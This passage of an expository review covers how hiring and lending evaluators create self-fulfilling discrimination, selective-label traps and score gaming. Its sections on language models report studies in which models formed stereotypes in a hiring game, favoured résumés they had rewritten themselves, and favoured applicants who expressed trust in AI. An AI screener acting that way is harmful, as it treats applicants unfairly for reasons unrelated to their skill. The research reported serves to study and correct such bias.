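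Using a separate model for each group can do harm when skill is hard to judge even within a group. Coate and Loury's problem then returns, because the best rule for a group depends on how many of its members are already qualified. Liu and colleagues extend Coate and Loury's condition for multiple equilibria to any number of features, so collecting more data on each applicant doesn't remove the problem unless the data come close to revealing who is qualified.

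In the three-score example, separate models can keep a group at a low qualification rate. Suppose two equally large groups take that test, and 40% of one and 80% of the other are qualified. A model trained only on the low group rejects B, which keeps that group at 40%. A shared model is trained on a population that is 60% qualified. Because this is above the tipping belief of 50%, the model accepts B from everyone, and the low group rises to 80%. But if the low group made up more than three quarters of applicants, the shared model would reject B, and the other group would fall to 40% too.

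A shared model therefore does well when the groups' signals are similar and enough of the combined population is qualified. Separate models do well when the signals differ but are easy to read within each group. When signals differ between groups and are also hard to read, as they may be in real decisions, the theory alone doesn't show which is better.

Lending in the United States seems to be such a case. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million consumers to study how well a widely used credit score predicted default among mortgage applicants. For rejected applicants, they used defaults on other debts, such as car loans. Measured by AUC, the score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group or giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training did little to close the gap. Differences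 in the credit files, such as having few loans or a short history, explained about half of it. Blattner and Nelson did not study whether people respond by investing less, but their results suggest that separate models would not make applicants' creditworthiness easy to judge in this market.

An institution could instead accept that the signals differ and adjust the reward. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) propose randomising some decisions so that both groups face the same true and false positive rates, then changing the stakes until both groups behave alike. If all of one group's costs were a quarter higher, its reward would have to be a quarter higher too. The groups would then have the same error rates and the same share of qualified people, but the same decision would be worth more to members of one group than to members of the other.

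### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested separate models and subsidies in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve published as summary statistics by race. The data show how scores were distributed among people who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt and among people who didn't. These distributions overlap heavily in every racial group, so no rule based on scores comes close to separating people who fell behind from people who didn't.

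The scores come from real data, but the behaviour is simulated. People can make an effort to gain the means to repay a loan, for example by finding and keeping a stable job. Those who make the effort always repay, and everyone else always defaults. Each person then gets a score drawn from the distribution for their group and repayment status. The bank sets a rule for whom to approve, the next cohort responds to it, and the bank updates the rule.

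With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate models raised the share of White and Asian applicants who invested and lowered the share of Black and Hispanic applicants who did, in each case by less than three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues then chose cost distributions with two peaks, so that a group with its own model could settle at more than one level of investment. They ran this version on only the Asian and Hispanic groups, and the effects were much larger. When the starting rate was too low or too high, separate models left one of the two groups investing far less than it would have under a shared model. This confirms that the trap can occur with realistic score distributions, but not how common it is, because they picked the costs to produce it.

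To test subsidies, they lowered the average cost of investing for Black applicants and left other groups' costs alone. This generally increased investment by Black applicants under both shared and separate models, although large subsidies reduced investment by other groups. But when the average cost went below 0.35, the final investment rate for Black applicants fell. In at least one such case, with separate models and an average cost of 0.30, the system had started to cycle, and the reported rate was an average over the cycle. Their theory guarantees that a subsidy creates a better equilibrium, but not that retraining will reach it.

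Liu and colleagues warn that the simulation is illustrative and not a policy recommendation. They say a test on a real application would need data from randomised trials. The assumption about behaviour is particularly doubtful in lending, because a capable business owner can still default after an economic shock. The simulation shows what retraining could do if borrowers behaved as the model assumes, but it provides no evidence that they do.

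### Unequal pay for equally good candidates

In all the models above, the groups end up with different shares of qualified people. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) shows that a hiring market can treat groups unequally even when all candidates are equally good and remain so. In its model, every match between a firm and a candidate creates the same surplus, and the two bargain over how to split it. The side that makes the first offer is chosen at random. If the other side refuses, either can leave to look for another match, or they can bargain for another round, in which the surplus is worth less.

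Suppose everyone expects blue candidates to hold out for a large share and orange candidates to settle for a small one. If an orange candidate asks for more, the firm can refuse, because it expects better terms by continuing. If a firm offers a blue candidate too little, the candidate can refuse for the same reason. Nobody gains by departing from the expected split, so the expectation sustains itself. Kamp and Fish prove that such unequal splits can be equilibria. Even with equal numbers of blue and orange candidates, the difference between their shares can exceed half of the surplus.

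They also show that learning algorithms can arrive at unequal splits. In a simpler two-round game, a firm and a candidate each use a program that keeps choosing whatever would have worked best so far, with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. In one example, the firm starts by offering half the surplus to each of two candidates. If offers move in steps of 5% of the surplus, one candidate ends up with 5% and the other with 95%, only because their programs began with different demands. The result depends on the starting strategies and on how the programs break ties, so it shows only that such splits are possible.

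A rule that judged everyone perfectly would equalise the groups in Liu and colleagues' model. Better tests would not solve the problem in Kamp and Fish's market, because the firms there already know that the candidates are equally good.

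## When the evaluator learns only from the people it accepts

In the models so far, the evaluator knows how many people in each group are qualified. Real evaluators mostly learn this from the people they accept. An employer finds out how well someone does a job by hiring them, and a bank finds out whether someone repays by lending to them. Computer scientists call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail decisions, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

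An evaluator's low belief about a group can last because people respond to it and make it true, as in the self-fulfilling loop. With selective labels, it can also last while it is false, because an evaluator that rejects the group collects no evidence against the belief.

### What a strict rule never reveals

Suppose that skill is fixed. In the three-score example, 80% of a group is qualified, but the employer believes that only 30% is. It therefore estimates that someone with a B has a 56% chance of being qualified, and rejects everyone with that score. Out of 1,000 applicants, it hires the 320 who score A. All of them turn out to be qualified, as it forecast, since only qualified people score A. It rejects 520 people with a B, of whom 480 are qualified. Its payoff is 320, less than half of the possible 680, but it can't discover the mistake from its hiring records.

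An employer that knew how the test works could still notice that something was wrong. If only 30% of the group were qualified, 120 people would score A, not 320. So the scores of all applicants, including the rejected ones, provide some evidence about the group. But a trained model usually has to learn what a score means from outcomes. If it has outcomes only for people with an A, its data can't show whether all, some or none of the 520 people with a B are qualified.

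If people can choose whether to invest, the strict rule moves the next cohort to the low equilibrium, where 40% are qualified. The employer's estimate of 30% is still wrong, but rejecting people with a B is now its best policy. An employer that saw everyone's outcomes could have corrected its estimate in time, but one that sees only its own hires may never do so.

The obvious remedy is *exploration*, which means making some decisions partly to learn from them. If the employer had hired one in ten of the people with a B while 80% of the group was qualified, it would have gained 48 good workers and 4 bad ones, made a profit and discovered its error. Once the group has fallen to 40%, the employer would gain 24 good workers and 12 bad ones, lose money and confirm that the strict rule is correct. So a small experiment can correct a false belief but not a self-fulfilling one. An experiment could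 also change behaviour, but for over half the group to invest, applicants would have to know about it and the employer would have to accept more than a quarter of the people with a B.

### Testing a model on the people it accepted

Training only on accepted people can distort a model even without differences between groups. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies predictions that change the population they describe when outcomes are observed only for accepted people (selective labels). In one of its examples, everyone the model accepts has the same value of the only feature and turns out well. Refitting the model only to these people pushes its single weight to the largest value allowed, because the training data include no rejected people to limit it. The paper then examines ways to use the features of rejected people, which the evaluator has even though it doesn't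 observe their outcomes.

Audits have the same problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants. Blattner and Nelson got around this by looking at how rejected mortgage applicants repaid other debts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compare groups only among accepted people. In the three-score example, if one group is in the low equilibrium and the other in the high one, 100% of the people hired from the low group are qualified, compared with 95% from the high group. An auditor who looked only at employees might conclude that the low group was doing slightly better, although the employer turns away 60% of the low group's qualified members. The auditor could compare acceptance rates,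 which are 16% and 84% here, without knowing any outcomes, but these don't show how many of the rejected people were qualified.

### Losing the ability to judge a group

An evaluator can also stop hiring from a group even when it is right about the group's average skill. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, assume that a firm is better at judging applicants from groups it has recently hired from. Those hires provide performance data and may help assess applicants with similar backgrounds. The advantage fades as employees leave and jobs change.

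The model starts from Phelps's noisy score. Skill has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group, and the noise in the score has variance σ². The firm's best estimate of an applicant's skill is the score divided by 1 + σ². It hires everyone whose estimate is above a standard τ, which is higher than the average skill. More noise pulls all the estimates towards the average, so fewer of them reach the standard. The share of the group that the firm hires is

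q = Pr(Z > τ√(1 + σ²)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. If P is the size of the group, the noise in the next round is

σ²_next = 1 / (Pq)^b,

where b > 0 sets how strongly recent hires reduce the noise. Fewer hires mean more noise, and more noise means fewer hires.

Baek and Makhdoumi prove that if the standard is too high, hiring from the group always dwindles to zero. If the standard is lower, hiring settles at a positive rate when the initial noise is below a threshold and goes to zero when the noise is above it.

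With τ = 1 and b = 1, a firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 16% of any group. If group size is measured so that one unit of recent hires brings the noise variance down to the variance of skill, the threshold for a group of size 12 is a noise variance of about 2.0. If the noise variance starts at 1.9, the hiring rate climbs from 4.4% to 6.7% and stays there. If it starts at 2.1, the rate is 3.9% in the first round, 3.0% in the seventh, 1.2% in the tenth and almost zero in the twelfth. For most of that time, the decline would be easy to mistake for chance.

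Smaller groups do worse, because the same hiring rate produces fewer hires to learn from:

| Group size | Noise must start below | Hiring then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | no level is low enough | 0% |
| 12 | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| 24 | 4.6 | 12.4% |

Even when both groups reach their better outcome, the firm hires a smaller share of the smaller group, although the two groups are equally skilled. If the firm has a fixed number of places, the groups also compete for them. When places are scarce enough and the firm starts out hiring both groups at the same rate, it ends up hiring no one from the smaller group.

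Two assumptions matter a great deal here. The first is that the standard is above the group's average, since a firm that accepted most applicants would accept even more of them if it knew less. This is similar to Coate and Loury's result that low expectations reinforce themselves in selective settings. The second is that noise can grow without limit. If data on other groups keep the noise below the threshold, every group recovers, which is an argument for a shared model when the groups' signals have similar meanings.

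To check the theory without assuming a formula for the noise, Baek and Makhdoumi simulated a firm that refits a predictor after every round using only its latest hires. Each round had 5,000 applicants with ten features each, and the firm set a standard that 30% of them would have met if the firm had known exactly how the features relate to skill. After 100 rounds, it was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25% of applicants, and it was more often still hiring when its initial dataset was larger. A key driver of the collapse in hiring, as they acknowledge, is regularisation, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights towards zero when data are scarce. With too little data, the predictor rated everyone as close to average, so nobody met the standard. A firm that shrank its estimates towards a model of all applicants instead might well avoid the collapse.

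In the basic model applicants make no choices, so the two groups remain equally skilled even if the firm hires from only one of them. Baek and Makhdoumi also study a version in which applicants can add to their skill through effort, for example by earning a certificate that the firm can see on a CV. This version still has two outcomes. Members of the group the firm keeps hiring make some effort, but in the other group effort shrinks to nothing as the noise grows, and a real difference in skill appears. This result requires that reaching the standard by effort alone take more effort than the job is worth. Otherwise, people whom the firm could not judge at all would be hired on their certificates.

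### Why a weak push fades

In this model, an intervention has a lasting effect only if it brings the noise below the threshold. Suppose the firm has stopped hiring from the group of size 12. If it hires 5% of the group in a single round, the noise falls to 1.67, which is below the threshold, and hiring then rises to 6.7% without further help. If it instead hires 4% in every round for twenty years, the noise stays above the threshold, at 2.08, and hiring returns to zero when the programme ends. Baek and Makhdoumi conclude that drastic short-term measures work better than mild long-term ones.

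The strength of the measure matters more than how short it is. The paper also considers a firm whose ability to judge a group depends partly on older hires, and finds that the threshold stays the same. If the latest round counts for only a tenth and the noise starts at 4, the firm has to hire 5% of the group for 19 rounds before the noise falls below the threshold. Hiring 15% would take nine rounds, while hiring 4% would never bring the noise below the threshold.

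### When early bad luck becomes permanent

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models hiring as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result only of the option chosen. Each firm hires one worker, and all firms share their records, which do not become less useful with age. The firms estimate a separate predictor for each group to allow for signals that differ between groups, although the groups are in fact identical.

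Suppose the first few minority workers happen to do badly. Firms then underestimate later minority candidates and hire majority candidates instead, so the estimate never improves. Overestimating a group does less harm, because firms keep hiring from it and soon see the results. Komiyama and Noda call the first case *perpetual underestimation*, meaning that no firm hires anyone from the group after an initial sampling period.

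How likely this is depends on the number of candidates from each group. With one candidate from each, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate, and the underestimate eventually disappears. The total loss from hiring the wrong people then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires lead to about ten times the loss. When each vacancy attracts many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks better than the minority candidate. In a simple version of the model with a single feature, Komiyama and Noda prove that this can permanently exclude minority candidates, with a probability that shrinks at most very slowly as the market grows. For a run of 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates per minority candidate are enough for the theorem to apply.

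Unlike the employer in Coate and Loury's model, these firms are wrong about the group, and hiring a few more minority candidates would reveal the error. No single firm has a reason to do so, because it would bear the risk while all firms shared the information. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy equal to the difference between a candidate's estimated skill and the highest skill plausible given the data. The subsidy is large for groups that firms know little about. It can end once there are enough data, because ordinary variation among candidates then leads firms to keep hiring some minority candidates. They also remark, without modeling it, that if workers could choose how much skill to acquire, being underestimated would discourage them and make the losses worse.

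A mild programme can work here because evidence accumulates. Baek and Makhdoumi point out that in bandit models, unlike in their own, hiring 100 people in one round is equivalent to hiring one person in each of 100 rounds. A screening system that keeps all its records is closer to the bandit model, provided that old records are still relevant to current applicants and jobs.

### Choosing where to look

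Evaluators also decide whom to examine in the first place. On platforms with customer ratings, this decision belongs to the customers. Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, model sellers whose quality changes over time between high and low. After a sale, the platform corrects a wrong rating with probability α. If quality switches at rate δ and a seller with a good rating makes ψ sales per year, the chance that she really is of high quality is

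1 − δ / (2δ + αψ).

With δ = 1 and α = 0.5, a good rating is right 90% of the time for sellers with 16 sales a year and 75% of the time for sellers with four. If buyers favour one group, good ratings in that group become more reliable, which justifies favouring it. The platform's rule treats both groups identically, so an audit of the rule would find no bias. This loop exists only among sellers with good ratings, because extra attention to badly rated sellers makes a bad rating stronger evidence against them, and buyers turn away again.

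In Echenique and Li's promotion model, the employer's unequal attention and the workers' unequal effort sustain each other, and the employer loses very little accuracy. In their numerical example, the promoted worker is productive 90% of the time, compared with 92% if the employer's attention were unlimited.

This lopsided outcome exists only when it is moderately difficult for the employer to assess workers closely. If close assessment is very easy, both workers make an effort and the employer compares them fairly. If it is very difficult, neither does so. Making assessment easier can therefore create discrimination as well as remove it, depending on how difficult it was before. Echenique and Li suggest that this may be why training programmes that tell managers to slow down and think have had mixed results. The employer's preference for the lopsided outcome depends on the two workers competing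 for one promotion. If it judged each worker separately, discrimination would not generally be its most profitable option.

### Language models that form stereotypes

Arrow's theory leaves the first low expectation to be explained by history. Chance can also produce one, as it does in the bandit model and in an experiment with language models. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The player advises the mayor of an invented city on filling vacancies in 20 occupations. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks an applicant and learns at once whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

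The occupations fall into four classes, including high-status caring jobs (such as doctor) and low-status jobs with little caring (such as janitor). Wu and colleagues measured segregation with an index that is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one class. Choosing at random gives 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84, the leading language models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Each model played 30 times with each style of prompt, and the jobs each group got varied between runs about as much as they did for people, so the models had learned the pattern from the results of each game, not from associations with the invented names. Newer and larger models segregated more than older ones from the same family, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias. All the models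 date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

The 90% success rate makes these results look worse than they are, because every applicant was equally good and a model lost nothing by repeating whatever had worked first. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, so that early choices usually failed, the models explored more and segregated less, though most still segregated more than random choice would.

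In another version, each group really was best at one class of job, with success rates ranging from 75% to 90%. When asked afterwards which group was best at a given job, two models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models explored too little, but even a player who divided hires evenly would have seen only two or three people from each group in each class of job, far too few to tell 90% from 85%. The models did no better with 80 rounds (26.2%), which is somewhat stronger evidence that they explored too little.

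Raising the models' temperature, the setting that makes their answers more random, made little difference. Telling them to be fair helped only some of them. Information about individuals helped more. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education cut the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo cut it by 0.42. With real racial groups and stereotyped occupations, the two models tested also segregated heavily, but much more consistently from run to run. This suggests that they were mostly reproducing stereotypes from their training.

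The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired someone from the same group for the same class of job. It brought almost every model except Gemini below the level of random choice. But when Wu and colleagues made the groups actually differ in which jobs they did well, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. Whoever sets such a bonus therefore needs some idea of whether the groups differ, which a system that has explored too little can't provide.

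## When people can improve the score without the skill

In most of the models so far, applicants can either become skilled or do nothing. Real applicants can usually also imitate skill, for example by paying for test coaching or having an AI system write their cover letter.

Suppose imitation costs k and raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from FPR to FPR′. It is worthwhile if w(FPR′ − FPR) is more than k. A person who would otherwise imitate invests only if

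C < w(TPR − FPR′) + k.

In the first example, the €4,000 course raised the data analyst's chance of getting the job from 30% to 80%. If a free writing tool raises her chance without the course to 50%, and her chance with the course stays at 80%, the course adds only 30 points. Those points are worth €3,000 to her, less than the course costs, so she skips it.

### Free imitation in the three-score example

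Suppose unqualified people can raise their chance of a B from 20% to 60% without effort or expense. Qualified people still get an A 40% of the time and a B 60%.

| Who gets the job | TPR | FPR | Incentive gap Δ | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 40% |
| A and B, no imitation | 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 80% |
| A and B, free imitation | 100% | 60% | 0.4 | 40% |

A B is now equally common among qualified and unqualified people, so it gives the employer no information. The employer should accept people with a B only if it already believes that at least 75% of the group is qualified. But the gap is 0.4 whether it accepts them or not, so only 40% of the group invests, and the employer rejects people with a B. The 80% equilibrium no longer exists, which leaves only the 40% one.

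A group that starts at 80% gets there in two steps. Suppose the first cohort discovers the trick after deciding whether to invest. Out of 1,000 applicants, 480 qualified and 120 unqualified people then score B. The employer keeps accepting them because 80% are qualified, but its payoff drops from 680 to 440. The next cohort knows about the trick in advance, so only 40% invest. Now 240 qualified and 360 unqualified people score B. Accepting them would give the employer a payoff of −680, so it rejects them and earns 160. Unqualified people's chance of getting the job has fallen to zero, from 20% before anyone could imitate.

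Imitation can do this damage even if a B is still some evidence that a person is qualified. If imitation raises an unqualified person's chance of a B to just over 36%, slightly less than 64% of the group would invest when the employer accepts B. Fewer than 75% of the people with a B would then be qualified, so the employer would stop accepting them.

As with Patty and Penn's three-score test, the employer's beliefs about a group no longer affect how many of its members invest. Two groups with investment rates of 80% and 40% would therefore become equal, but only because the first would fall to 40%. A designer could not prevent this by committing to accept B, since the gap would still be 0.4.

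If only one group can imitate, a shared model can harm the other group too. Suppose two equally large groups both have investment rates of 80%, and only blue applicants can use the trick. Blue investment falls to 40%. Only 64% of all applicants with a B are then qualified, so the shared model rejects applicants with a B, and orange investment also falls to 40%. Orange applicants avoid this only if blue applicants make up no more than 30% of the total, or if the employer uses separate models.

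### Falling back on what the evaluator already believes

When a score carries less information about the individual, the evaluator has to rely more on its belief about the group. Without imitation, a person with a B has a 92% chance of being qualified in a group where 80% are qualified, and a 67% chance in a group where 40% are. If a B carries no information, the chances are 80% and 40%, so the gap between two people with the same score grows from 25 points to 40. The same happens in Phelps's model if some people are better at gaming the score than others, because those differences add noise to the score and the employer puts more weight on the group average.

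Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, examine the extreme case of this argument. Their employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history, and can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Applicants can inflate the report by spending time or money. If everyone had to spend the same amount, the employer could allow for the inflation. This becomes harder when some people can inflate a report with much less time or money than others, for reasons unrelated to their skill. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the hiring rule that is best for society chooses almost the same people as a rule that ignores reports. The result covers every possible rule, including complicated ones that involve lotteries.

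People from a group with fewer credentials would lose a way of showing what they can do, even though credentials are not the same as group membership. The burden on applicants matters too. An employer that cares only about whom it hires may keep demanding reports that no longer help it choose. In some cases, applicants then spend nearly as much on the reports as the job is worth.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

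Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. They used a language model to grade how well each cover letter was tailored to the job posting. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, workers who spent longer on an application sent better-tailored letters and were more likely to complete the job successfully. Improving a letter's grade by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26.

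In applications sent after March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones came from workers who had spent less time on them, and a good letter no longer predicted success on the job. The value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation score rose from $28 to $46. As the theory predicts, employers relied less on the letter and more on what they already knew. However, a reputation score records an individual's past work, so this does not show that employers relied more on group membership.

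Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the hiring market before ChatGPT, then simulated that market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These changes are large because employers had little other information about ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

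These figures come from a simulation in which letters carry no information. Real employers still placed some value on a good letter in 2024, so the effect then was probably smaller. The model also holds ability fixed, so it can't show whether workers would put less effort into learning skills.

### What AI screeners reward

Many employers now use AI systems to read applications that other AI systems helped to write. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common and had several models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own version and the original. After adjustment for measured differences in writing quality, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own version. The bias is the difference between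 the two selection rates, so 82% means that the model picked its own version 91% of the time. Models often picked their own version even when human judges preferred the original.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists. In each pool, five candidates had two résumés each, one with a summary they wrote themselves and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model shortlisted four of the ten. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%. Combining its vote with those of two small models that had little bias cut the bias to 30%.

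The models in that experiment date from 2024, and their preferences among AI-written summaries were much weaker and less consistent. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a market where everyone uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

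Small differences in score can still change who is selected. In the worst pairing, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used one of the most favoured models. This pushed an average of 1.8 stronger candidates out of the top 25, in addition to about two whom random variation would have displaced anyway. If the stronger candidates count as qualified, the true positive rate falls by seven points and the false positive rate rises by seven, so the incentive gap shrinks by almost 15 points. Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will use the weaker tools. That seems plausible, but they use laptop models to represent applicants without a subscription, and many such applicants would probably use the free version of a commercial chatbot instead.

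The evaluators' preferences came mostly from measurable features of the text. They rewarded similarity to the job advertisement by far the most, followed by readability. An applicant can improve both by asking an AI system for another draft. Such tailoring lost much of its value to employers on Freelancer.com once AI made it easy. An AI screener may therefore give the most credit to a feature that now provides little information about the applicant.

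Opinions can raise a score too. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI, keeping the qualifications the same. All seven screening models tested selected applicants who trusted AI more often than applicants who stressed checking its work. The difference in selection rates was 81 points for GPT-4o and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Applicants who expressed trust did not always do better than those with a neutral attitude, so the safest conclusion is that scepticism lowers the score. When the models compared different candidates, differences in qualifications limited the effect.

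Scores can be noisy even when nobody games them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that in many cases, leading models picked the better-qualified of two résumés less than 95% of the time, and that they had trouble treating equally qualified applicants alike.

### Performing for an AI

People also change how they present themselves when they know that an AI system will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, people rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In another, applicants for a real research pool ranked eight of their own traits, and those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical ones higher.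 The effect was small but appeared repeatedly.

A small shift can matter near a pass mark. If an employer required an average above 6 on the scale, 27% of participants would pass only under AI assessment. Some of them might have scored above 6 anyway, since people rarely give identical answers twice.

Participants had no information about what the AI rewarded, but they assumed it favored analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked them to write down why an algorithm might also be able to judge intuition, the effect disappeared. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. So people will adapt to a rule they have only guessed at, and if the guess is wrong, they may imitate something the evaluator doesn't reward.

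The judge's identity can also affect the work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. They told half the participants that ChatGPT would choose the winners and the other half that a graduate student would. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, and pasted text into 20% of them, compared with 10% in the other group. For a given length, both human graders and the AI rated their captions lower.

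Pasting does not explain that drop in quality, because captions with pasted text tended to get higher marks. An employer who just needs captions might be happy with them. In a hiring test, however, pasted text hides who can write a good caption.

### Rules that anticipate gaming

An evaluator can sometimes discourage imitation by making it less profitable. Suppose imitation costs 0.3 in the three-score example. If the employer accepts everyone with a B, imitation adds 40 percentage points to an unqualified person's chances, so everyone who does not invest will imitate. 70% invest, and the employer's payoff per 1,000 applicants is 700 − (3 × 180) = 160. Now suppose the employer announces that it will accept slightly fewer than three quarters of the people with a B, chosen at random. Imitation then adds less than 30 points and isn't worth the cost. About 70% still invest, and the payoff rises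 to about 460. But the employer has to keep its word even though, once nobody imitates, 88% of the people with a B are qualified and it would be tempted to accept them all.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies the same problem with a continuous score. A firm announces a pass mark, and each person chooses whether to improve, game the score or do nothing. Improving and gaming both raise the score by a random amount. Improving takes more effort but tends to raise the score more, and it makes an unqualified person qualified.

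What people do depends on how far they are from the pass mark. If improving doesn't take too much effort, those far below the mark do nothing, those somewhat closer improve, and those just below it game the score, because a small boost will probably be enough. If improving takes too much effort, nobody chooses it. A firm that ignores these responses sets its mark using people's original scores, which leaves many unqualified people close enough to get in by gaming.

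Under certain conditions on costs and scores, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher mark, purely for profit. Fewer unqualified people can then reach it by gaming. When improvement is affordable, more people improve, including unqualified people who now have no other way to pass. Qualified people with mediocre scores are worse off, because they would have passed under the lower mark and now have to game the score themselves.

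This is consistent with Coate and Loury's model, in which a stricter employer can discourage investment, because their model has no way to improve a score except by investing. A higher standard encourages investment if people who invest can meet it and people who imitate can't. It discourages investment if it also turns away many people who have invested. Rejecting everyone who scores B in the three-score example therefore discourages investment, because 60% of qualified people score B.

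Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also ran simulations based on American credit scores. Firms that anticipated gaming got more improvement from unqualified people in both racial groups compared. In groups that started out mostly unqualified, however, these firms set a lower mark than other firms, contrary to the theorem's main prediction that they would set a higher one. The simulations also assume larger gains from effort than their evidence supports. That evidence shows that improvement raises a credit score by 45 to 85 points, which is 8% to 15% of the usual range of 300 to 850, but the simulations let unqualified people who improve gain 45% to 85% of the range.

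The same simulations suggest that a fairness rule can encourage gaming. A firm that ignored gaming but had to accept equal shares of Black and White applicants lowered the passing mark sharply for Black applicants. Many of them were then accepted without improving, and fewer Black applicants became qualified than when there was no rule. A firm that anticipated gaming lowered the mark only a little and avoided most of this drop in qualified applicants.

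### Redesigning the test

Changing the pass mark does little if imitation is free, because the test itself no longer separates people. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, argue that a different kind of test still can. In their model, candidates compete on performance, and a candidate's expected performance is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ),

where a is creative effort, θ is expertise, b is routine effort and γ is the capability of AI. Creative effort achieves more in the hands of an expert. Routine effort achieves the same for everyone, and better AI makes it more productive. While creative effort still pays, experts perform better and the employer can identify them. If AI makes routine effort so productive that nobody bothers with the creative part, everyone performs alike and the test reveals nothing.

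Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend tests that consist mainly of diagnosis, judgement and open-ended problems. They give the example of an interview Google is piloting, in which candidates debug software with an AI assistant and interviewers assess how well the candidates direct the assistant and check its answers.

Their evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website. In their regressions, stronger competitors used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but a similar number of routine techniques. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether such tests still work when everyone has a capable AI assistant. They also assume in their model that AI helps only with routine work. AI systems now do much of the design and problem-solving that the paper counts as creative, so employers would have to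 keep finding tasks on which expertise still makes a difference.

The three-score example suggests that some redesigns would help more than others. Suppose imitation has already brought a group down to 40%. If the employer then blocks imitation, for example by supervising the test, an unqualified person's chance of a B returns to 20% and the 80% equilibrium exists again. But the group stays at 40%, because an employer that believes 40% are qualified still rejects B. Suppose instead that the employer adds a task that only skilled people can do, so that 70% of qualified people score A instead of 40%. The employer accepts everyone with an A whatever it believes about the group, so the gap rises to 0.7 and 70% invest, even if imitation still takes no effort.

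Qiu and colleagues also recommend concentrating rewards on the best performers. In the three-score example, the closest equivalent is making the job more valuable, which works less well when imitation is free. Without imitation, raising the job's value from 1 to 1.25 was enough to get everyone in the low group to invest. With free imitation, the employer doesn't accept B until the value reaches 1.875, and even then only 75% invest.

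An employer can use a better test for only some applicants. Qian and Yu propose a two-track system in which the employer admits people with strong credentials directly and lets some of the others qualify through a demanding report. The standard has to be high enough that faking the report isn't worthwhile even for the unskilled people who could do it most easily. Qian and Yu also describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which AI makes application materials less informative and the firm starts rejecting inexperienced people who would have been good hires. Adding a fairly cheap assessment before the expensive one gives those applicants a chance again.

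## Do people respond as the theory says

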